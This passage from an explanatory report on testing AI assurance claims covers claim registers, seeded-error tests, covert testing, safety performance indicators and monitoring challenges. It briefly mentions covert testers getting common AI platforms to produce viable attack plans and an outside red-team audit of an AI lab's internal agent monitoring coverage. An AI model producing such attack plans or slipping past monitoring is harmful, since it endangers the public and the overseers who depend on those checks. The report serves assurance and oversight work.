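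AI errors can also cluster, as trading losses do. A software update can introduce the same fault into every copy of a system at once, as happened when Waymo's cars began passing school buses. Many errors in one week may then have a single cause, so counting them as independent would misstate how often such faults occur.

A penalty for failing to meet a claim can also encourage developers to claim less. Banks have some reason not to be too cautious, because a higher VaR requires them to hold more capital, although many reported a VaR that was too high in calm years. A company selling a hiring program that agrees with recruiters in 80% of cases could declare 60% and almost never fail a test. Its main reason to declare more would be that customers compare products on accuracy.

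## How an organisation can test its own assurance claims

Supervisors chose the claim, the measure and the penalty for the Basel backtest. An organisation that uses AI usually has to choose all three itself. It can list its claims, decide which to test first, write down what result would count as a failure, and then run a test that suits the claim.

### The claim register

Most organisations make assurance claims in many places, such as contracts, sales pages, impact assessments and reports to regulators. A claim register brings them together. Each entry states the claim in its six parts, from property to period. It then lists the assumptions under the claim, the evidence the organisation holds, and whether that evidence is modelled or measured. A shortened register for the online pharmacy might look like this:

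| Claim | Main assumption | Evidence held | Kind | Harm if false | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 dosing answers give a wrong dose | Test questions resemble customers' questions | 300 test answers without an error | Modelled | Severe | Weak |
| The pharmacist stops 95% of wrong doses | The pharmacist has time to check each answer | A job description | Modelled | Severe | Very weak |
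| The misuse filter blocks requests for advice on abusing medicines | Customers phrase such requests as the supplier's testers did | The supplier's report on an older version | Modelled | Severe | Weak |
| The log contains every dosing answer | The app and the website use the same logging | A design document | Modelled | Moderate | Weak |
| Customers get a reply within ten seconds | The clock starts when the customer presses "send" | Live response times | Measured | Minor | Strong |

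The only claim with measured support is the one that matters least, because response times are the easiest thing on the list to collect.

Assumptions are the hardest column to fill in because people rarely write down what they take for granted. Asking what would have to change for the evidence to stop applying helps to identify them. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that each piece of evidence should also carry an expiry date and a record of the exact configuration it came from, including the model, prompts, tools and data. Srivastava is an independent researcher, and nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions, but most of its parts are standard practice in other fields.

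The register should also record who or what produced the evidence. In *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, Britto (2026) warns that code, tests and evaluations may all come from the same family of models and repeat the same mistake. If one language model wrote the pharmacy's 300 test questions and marked the answers, an error about children's doses could affect both, and the clean result would be weak evidence.

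### Which claims to test first

The pharmacy should start with the claims that would do the most harm if false and, among equally harmful ones, with those that have the weakest evidence. In the register above, the claim about the pharmacist comes first. Multiplying a harm score by a weakness score can mislead, because the scores only put claims in order and their product has no clear meaning. On scales from 1 to 5, for example, a claim with harm 2 and weakness 5 gets 10 points and outranks one with harm 4 and weakness 2, which gets 8.

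Srivastava judges harm as if no controls existed. Otherwise the pharmacy could rate a wrong dose from the chatbot as a minor problem because it expects the pharmacist to catch it, and then see no urgent reason to test either the chatbot or the pharmacist. An organisation should also spend some of its testing budget on randomly chosen claims, because the ranking rests on assumptions.

### What to fix before looking at data

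A test plan needs a measure, a threshold, a sample and a consequence, all fixed before anyone sees a result. Someone who already knows that reviewers caught 85% of errors can easily justify a threshold of 80%. OpenAI froze its forecasts for GPT-5.4 to prevent this kind of adjustment.

The plan also has to allow for a claim to be unresolved, as well as passed or failed. Srivastava's invented example is a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The developers claim that refunds over a set limit will go through in at most 10% of attempts to force one, a lenient threshold for a small pilot. They make 25 attempts and none succeeds, but the 95% interval for the true rate still reaches 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. The developers then add a separate authorisation service, and a reviewer from outside the team makes 60 more attempts. None succeeds, and the top of the interval falls to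 6.0%. The evidence now supports the claim, though only for that version and period. Under Srivastava's rules, an organisation may not fully deploy a system while a claim about serious harm is unresolved.

Organisations most often leave out the consequence of a failed test. Alsayed (2026) argues in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that monitoring systems typically report a problem without any agreed procedure for restricting or reassessing the system. Alsayed runs a firm that sells AI assurance, but the criticism holds whether or not an organisation buys such a service. The consequence can be simple. Under the Basel zones, for example, a high enough count of exceptions raises a bank's capital requirement. The pharmacy could require a second pharmacist to check every dosing answer after a failed test, and name the manager who has to arrange it.

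### Matching tests to claims

| Claim about | Suitable test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Silent run on live cases | Effects on people, since nobody acts on the output |
| Effects on people | Limited pilot, with a random comparison group if possible | Rare harms, and effects that take longer than the pilot |
| Reviewers and filters | Seeded errors | Kinds of error that nobody thought to seed |
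| Missed cases | Random checks of unflagged cases | Misses too rare to appear in the sample |
| Safeguards against misuse | Covert testing by outsiders | Attacks the testers did not try |
| Coverage of logs or monitoring | Comparison of logs with total activity | How well the monitoring works on what it covers |
| Any property after a fix or model change | The original test again, with fresh cases | Later changes that nobody notices |

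A silent run is a good way to test accuracy because it uses real inputs in their real proportions and exposes nobody to the system's mistakes. Whoever decides the correct answers should not see the system's output first. The run should last long enough to include busy periods and, where relevant, the end of the month.

A pilot is necessary when the claim concerns what happens to people, such as whether customers take their medicines correctly. Limiting the pilot to 5% of customers exposes fewer people, but each of them still faces the full risk. If a serious harm remains unresolved, Srivastava therefore also requires a tested control, outside the model, that keeps that harm from reaching anyone. A pilot also needs a stopping rule. Amsterdam stopped its welfare pilot after seeing biased results, but a limit fixed beforehand would have made that decision easier to defend.

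**Random checks of unflagged cases.** A filter's records show what it flagged, so its misses are invisible unless somebody looks for them. Suppose the pharmacy's filter flags 2,000 of 100,000 answers, and 600 of those turn out to contain a wrong dose. A pharmacist then checks 500 of the 98,000 unflagged answers at random and finds 2 wrong doses. That is a rate of 0.4%, or about 390 missed errors in all, so the filter appears to catch

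600 / (600 + 390) ≈ 61%.

Two errors in 500 unflagged answers are compatible with a true error rate from 0.05% to 1.4%, so the filter may have missed between about 50 and 1,400 errors and caught between 30% and 93% of all errors. The pharmacy would have to check several thousand unflagged answers to narrow these ranges much. It can check somewhat fewer if it samples more heavily from the answers that almost triggered the filter and gives each of those less weight in the calculation.

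In a covert test, outsiders pose as ordinary users, because staff who know about a test may behave more carefully than usual and a supplier who knows about it may tune the product to pass. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that covert testers used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. An organisation that commissions such tests needs someone senior who knows about them and can stop them, and an agreement on what happens to any dangerous output.

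An error rate calculated from a log applies only to the activity in the log. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on an outside audit that estimated how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity its monitoring covered. The pharmacy can do a simpler check by comparing its log with its supplier's bills. Suppose the supplier charged for 1,000,000 dosing answers, but the log contains only 820,000, with an error rate of 0.5 per 1,000, or 410 wrong doses. The claim allows 1,000 wrong doses across all the answers, so it holds only if the 180,000 missing answers contain no more than 590, or about 3.3 per 1,000. That is possible, but if answers go missing when the database connection fails, they are the ones most likely to be wrong.

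**Repeat tests.** A fix is a new claim, as the school bus remedy showed when Waymo's cars kept passing buses after the company had reported it complete. Repeating every test after every small change would be too expensive, so Srivastava suggests recording how strongly each piece of evidence depends on each component. A change then has a consequence that depends on its size:

| Evidence depends on the component | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
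|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer counts |
| Moderately | No action | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No action | No action | Review |

If the pharmacy's supplier replaces the language model, the accuracy results no longer count, but a test of whether the alert reaches the pharmacist's phone may still be valid. Srivastava acknowledges that 50 very small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a retest. The scheme also works only if the organisation knows about the change, so the pharmacy could ask the chatbot the same 100 questions every morning and investigate if the answers suddenly differ more than usual.

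### A worked example: do reviewers catch 95% of errors?

A payroll firm uses an AI system to calculate the final pay of employees who leave its clients' companies. Staff review each calculation. The firm tells clients that its reviewers catch 95% of wrong outputs, but it has never checked that figure.

The firm decides to seed 60 wrong calculations among the real ones over two weeks, much as airports project fictional threats into X-ray images. Software labels each seeded case and removes it before any money moves. The plan uses a 95% confidence interval and sets out three outcomes:

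- **The claim fails** if the whole interval lies below 95%. The firm then removes the figure from its contracts, and a second person reviews every payment above £5,000 until a retest.
- **The claim holds** if the whole interval lies at or above 95%.
- **The claim is unresolved** if the interval includes values on both sides of 95%. The firm then seeds more errors.

With 60 seeded errors, the claim fails if reviewers catch 52 or fewer. No result can confirm it, because even catching all 60 would give an interval starting at 94.0%. The rule of three would put that lower limit at 95% because it allows for error in only one direction, so the plan has to specify the type of interval. The firm accepts that the test cannot confirm the claim because it first wants a cheap way to find out whether the claim is badly wrong.

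The reviewers catch 51. The estimate is

51 / 60 = 85%.

The lower end of the interval is the catch rate that would produce 51 or more catches only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate that would produce 51 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Solving the binomial formula for these two rates gives an interval of 73.4% to 92.9%. The whole interval is below 95%, so the claim fails. If reviewers caught 95% of errors, the chance of 51 or fewer catches would be only 0.3%.

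If 2% of 50,000 monthly calculations are wrong, reviewers have 1,000 errors to catch. If they catch 85% of them rather than 95%, 150 errors reach clients each month instead of 50. Given the interval around the 85% figure, the number could be anywhere from 71 to 266.

The firm doesn't need more data to withdraw its claim, but it does if it wants to publish a new figure. To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *d* in either direction, it needs roughly

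*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

With *p* at 85%, the numbers are:

| Margin | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| 9 percentage points | About 60 |
| 5 percentage points | About 200 |
| 3 percentage points | About 545 |

Seeding 1% of the calculations would supply 500 errors a month, so the firm could reach the narrowest margin in just over a month. Confirming a 95% claim would take more seeded errors. If improved reviewers actually caught 97%, the firm would need a little over 800 for an 80% chance of showing that they beat 95%.

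The overall catch rate also depends on which errors the firm chose to seed. Suppose 40 of the seeded calculations had a wrong total and 20 left out unused holiday pay, and that reviewers caught 39 of the wrong totals (98%) but only 12 of the omissions (60%). They caught 85% overall, but if real errors are split evenly between the two kinds, the rate in practice would be about 79%. The firm can also use the breakdown to choose a remedy, such as adding a separate box on the screen for holiday pay.

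After adding the box, the firm seeds 60 new errors, and reviewers catch 57. The improvement may be due to chance, because a gap at least this large between the two tests would occur about one time in eight even if nothing had changed. The new interval for the catch rate runs from 86% to 99%, so the claim, which failed the first test, is now unresolved. The firm should also have someone recheck a sample of rejected calculations for false alarms.

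In Srivastava's scheme, a claim of human oversight fails if the reviewer can't block or reverse the action, however many errors they notice. A team's measurement of its own reviewers also isn't enough to support a claim about serious harm.

### Safety performance indicators

A test covers one period, and a claim can become false later. Safety performance indicators are meant to detect this. They are central to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define one as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to revise the argument. Passengers may value smooth cornering in a self-driving car, but it is not usually a safety performance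 indicator because no safety claim depends on it.

Safety performance indicators can be lagging or leading. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators pick up earlier signs of trouble, such as a car repeatedly failing to detect pedestrians with one of its sensors. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with the harm that followed, and adjusting the indicators if the predictions were wrong. For the pharmacy, confirmed wrong doses would be a lagging indicator, and the share of answers given while the drug database was unreachable would be a leading one.

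A single event doesn't always violate a threshold. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that meets this budget would average one incident over that distance, with a 2% chance of four or more. Over only 1 million kilometres, the same fleet would have just a 1% chance of any incident, so a single one warrants immediate investigation.

Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, examine how such indicators can fail. A violated indicator means that its claim is false, but a claim can also be false when its indicator has not been violated. Waymo's crash rate, for example, did not reflect the cars that drove past school buses without hitting anyone. Large safety cases also contain too many claims for each to have an indicator.

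The warning may also come too late. Suppose the pharmacy checks 500 dosing answers a week and raises an alarm if three or more are wrong. If the error rate is at the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000, there will be a false alarm about once every 70 weeks, which is tolerable. If an update raises the error rate to 5 in 1,000, the alarm has a 46% chance of going off in any given week, so it takes about two weeks on average. With 20,000 dosing questions a week, customers would receive about 200 wrong answers in the meantime. A bigger sample or a leading indicator would shorten the delay.

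Ratiu and colleagues propose finding such weaknesses with indicators that check the other indicators. The simplest counts cases where harm occurred without an early warning. Each case shows that the existing indicators missed something, but only after the harm has happened. They present this as a starting point and do not test it on a fleet.

### Safety cases that update from live data

When an indicator refutes a claim, the safety case should change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a way to automate part of this updating. Before release, engineers build a partial case and mark which claims still need evidence from operation and which assumptions the software will monitor. Once the system is running, new data can strengthen, weaken or reopen a claim. The tools update some links between evidence and claims automatically, but engineers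 still have to make others by hand.

Some organisations already combine monitoring with other forms of assurance. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case works together with a monitor for inputs unlike its training data. It also describes ACR Assess-AI, which monitors medical imaging AI across several healthcare facilities and has experts follow up the automated findings.

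*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence and changes slow enough for people to manage. With AI agents, all three assumptions may fail, because prompts, tools and generated code keep changing, and another AI tool may have selected or summarised the evidence. An automatically updated safety case could then look current even though no person has understood it for months.

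Researchers also disagree about how to express the result. The 2025 framework gives each claim a numerical confidence score that changes with the data. Britto warns against reducing evidence to a single score too early. A score is useful for deciding what to look at, but a score of 0.8 could mean good evidence about all customers, or excellent evidence about adults and none about children. The pharmacy would need to respond differently in each case.

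Another disagreement is about who acts when evidence weakens. In Srivastava's register, the software reports that a decision is needed and leaves it to a person. Britto wants an AI agent's permissions to shrink automatically. For the pharmacy, it makes sense to automate reductions in permissions. If the accuracy evidence expires at midnight, the chatbot can immediately start sending every dosing answer to a pharmacist. A person should decide when to restore permissions, because restoring them by mistake could harm customers.

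### What makes monitoring hard in practice

In 2025 a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers.

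Several of the problems they describe would affect the payroll firm or the pharmacy directly:

- **Missing answers.** To measure accuracy, an organisation has to know the right answer, which often arrives late, costs too much or never becomes available.
- **No baseline.** Participants asked whether anyone had established what normal performance looked like, and what size of deviation should trigger action. Some did not know what they were supposed to do after detecting an anomaly.
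- **Scattered records.** Logs sit in different parts of a distributed system, or with different companies. Staff may also use AI services through personal accounts that their employer cannot see.
- **Poor feedback.** Users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, and those who do respond are often the unhappy ones.
- **Cost and staff.** Long tasks by AI agents are especially expensive to monitor, and organisations struggle to hire people who know what to measure.
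- **Weak incentives.** Customers may not pay extra for monitoring, and companies may prefer not to publish what it finds. One participant complained that approval for a field study involving people can take months even when the study is exempt from full review.

Rao and colleagues also found that workshop participants talked more about how people interact with AI systems, while a larger share of the literature dealt with security. This suggests that practitioners have problems with users that researchers have not studied much, although the participants and publications are not representative samples of practice and research.

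The publication lists difficulties without ranking or solving them. It also doesn't show how common each one is, since a single workshop comment was enough for inclusion. But it helps explain why organisations monitor so little even when nobody objects to the idea. A firm can deal with a missing baseline or an undefined response by writing a better plan. But if the right answer never becomes available, the firm has to change the claim to one it can check.

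### Objections to testing in live use

**Privacy limits access to the data.** For many systems, the organisation that holds the records can address this by running the test itself and releasing only totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists. Totals can hide problems in small groups, but releasing finer detail makes it easier to identify individuals. Rao and colleagues note that even a record without a name can reveal a person through its timestamps and a description of what they did. The objection still holds where the law or a contract prevents the supplier and the customer from combining their data and neither has enough to test the claim alone.

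**Live tests expose people to harm.** Silent runs and seeded errors avoid most of this exposure, so the risk of harm is a poor reason not to measure accuracy or how well review works. It remains a serious objection to pilots, because observing how a system affects people requires letting it affect some of them. A pilot exposes fewer people than releasing the system to everyone at once, but if the organisation would otherwise not use the system, the pilot creates a new risk and needs a separate justification.

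**Interventions hide the outcomes they prevent.** If a bank blocks a payment because a model flagged it, the bank may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent, so a correct block can look like a false alarm. Interventions also make it harder to detect that a model is getting worse, a problem that one participant in the NIST workshop raised as an open question.

One solution is to let a few flagged cases through at random. The bank could do this with 1 in 100 small payments, at its own expense, and see how many turn out to be fraudulent. Nobody should do the same with wrong doses. There, the pharmacy can compare results with the control switched on and off in a test environment. Srivastava gives an invented example in which failures cause harm in 12 of 40 trials without a control and 1 of 80 with it. The simple estimate is a 96% reduction. A cautious estimate divides the highest plausible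 rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it:

0.068 / 0.166 ≈ 0.41, or a 59% reduction.

This is still modelled evidence, because the failures are staged. For severe harms, the objection therefore has only a partial answer.

**Indicators become targets.** Participants in the NIST workshops cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it stood for once people are under pressure to improve it. They also cited the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to find. If the payroll firm pays a bonus for catching seeded errors, reviewers may learn to recognise them, perhaps because they always involve round numbers. The measured catch rate could then reach 98% even as reviewers catch a smaller share of real errors.

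The firm can make seeded errors harder to recognise by changing them regularly and asking someone outside the review team to write them. It can also recheck a random sample of approved calculations. Reviewers cannot learn to recognise these in advance, because the firm selects them after the review. If results from the seeded errors and the random sample diverge, the firm should trust the random sample. These precautions reduce the problem but need constant work, and managers who want a good number can undermine them.

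Some failures are too rare to measure in a practical amount of time, which is a valid objection to relying on measurement. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about software on which lives depend, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with commercial aircraft, where catastrophic failures must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours without a failure, or around 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

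A popular chatbot with 100 million conversations a day reaches a billion in ten days. But real people have those conversations, so any failure harms someone before the company can learn from it. The company also has to recognise the failure. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1 in every 100,000 harmless conversations, it produces about 10,000 false alarms in a billion conversations, and staff have to find the one real failure among them. By the time they have, the company may have replaced the model.

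The calculation is still worth doing, although it assumes that nothing about the system or its surroundings changes. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* concedes that this assumption is normally wrong. But if there is too little evidence to support the claim even under this favourable assumption, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

Organisations can do two things about rare failures, although neither measures their rate. They can investigate every minor failure as a possible precursor of a major one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. They can also limit what the AI can do. An AI system that flies a drone may be impossible to verify, but a conventional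 navigation system can check whether the drone is inside its permitted airspace and take over if it is not. The pharmacy could add a fixed table of maximum doses and block any answer that exceeds them. Pharmacists can check such a table line by line, so the pharmacy would no longer depend on the chatbot to avoid the largest overdoses. The table would not catch a dose that is dangerous only for a particular customer.
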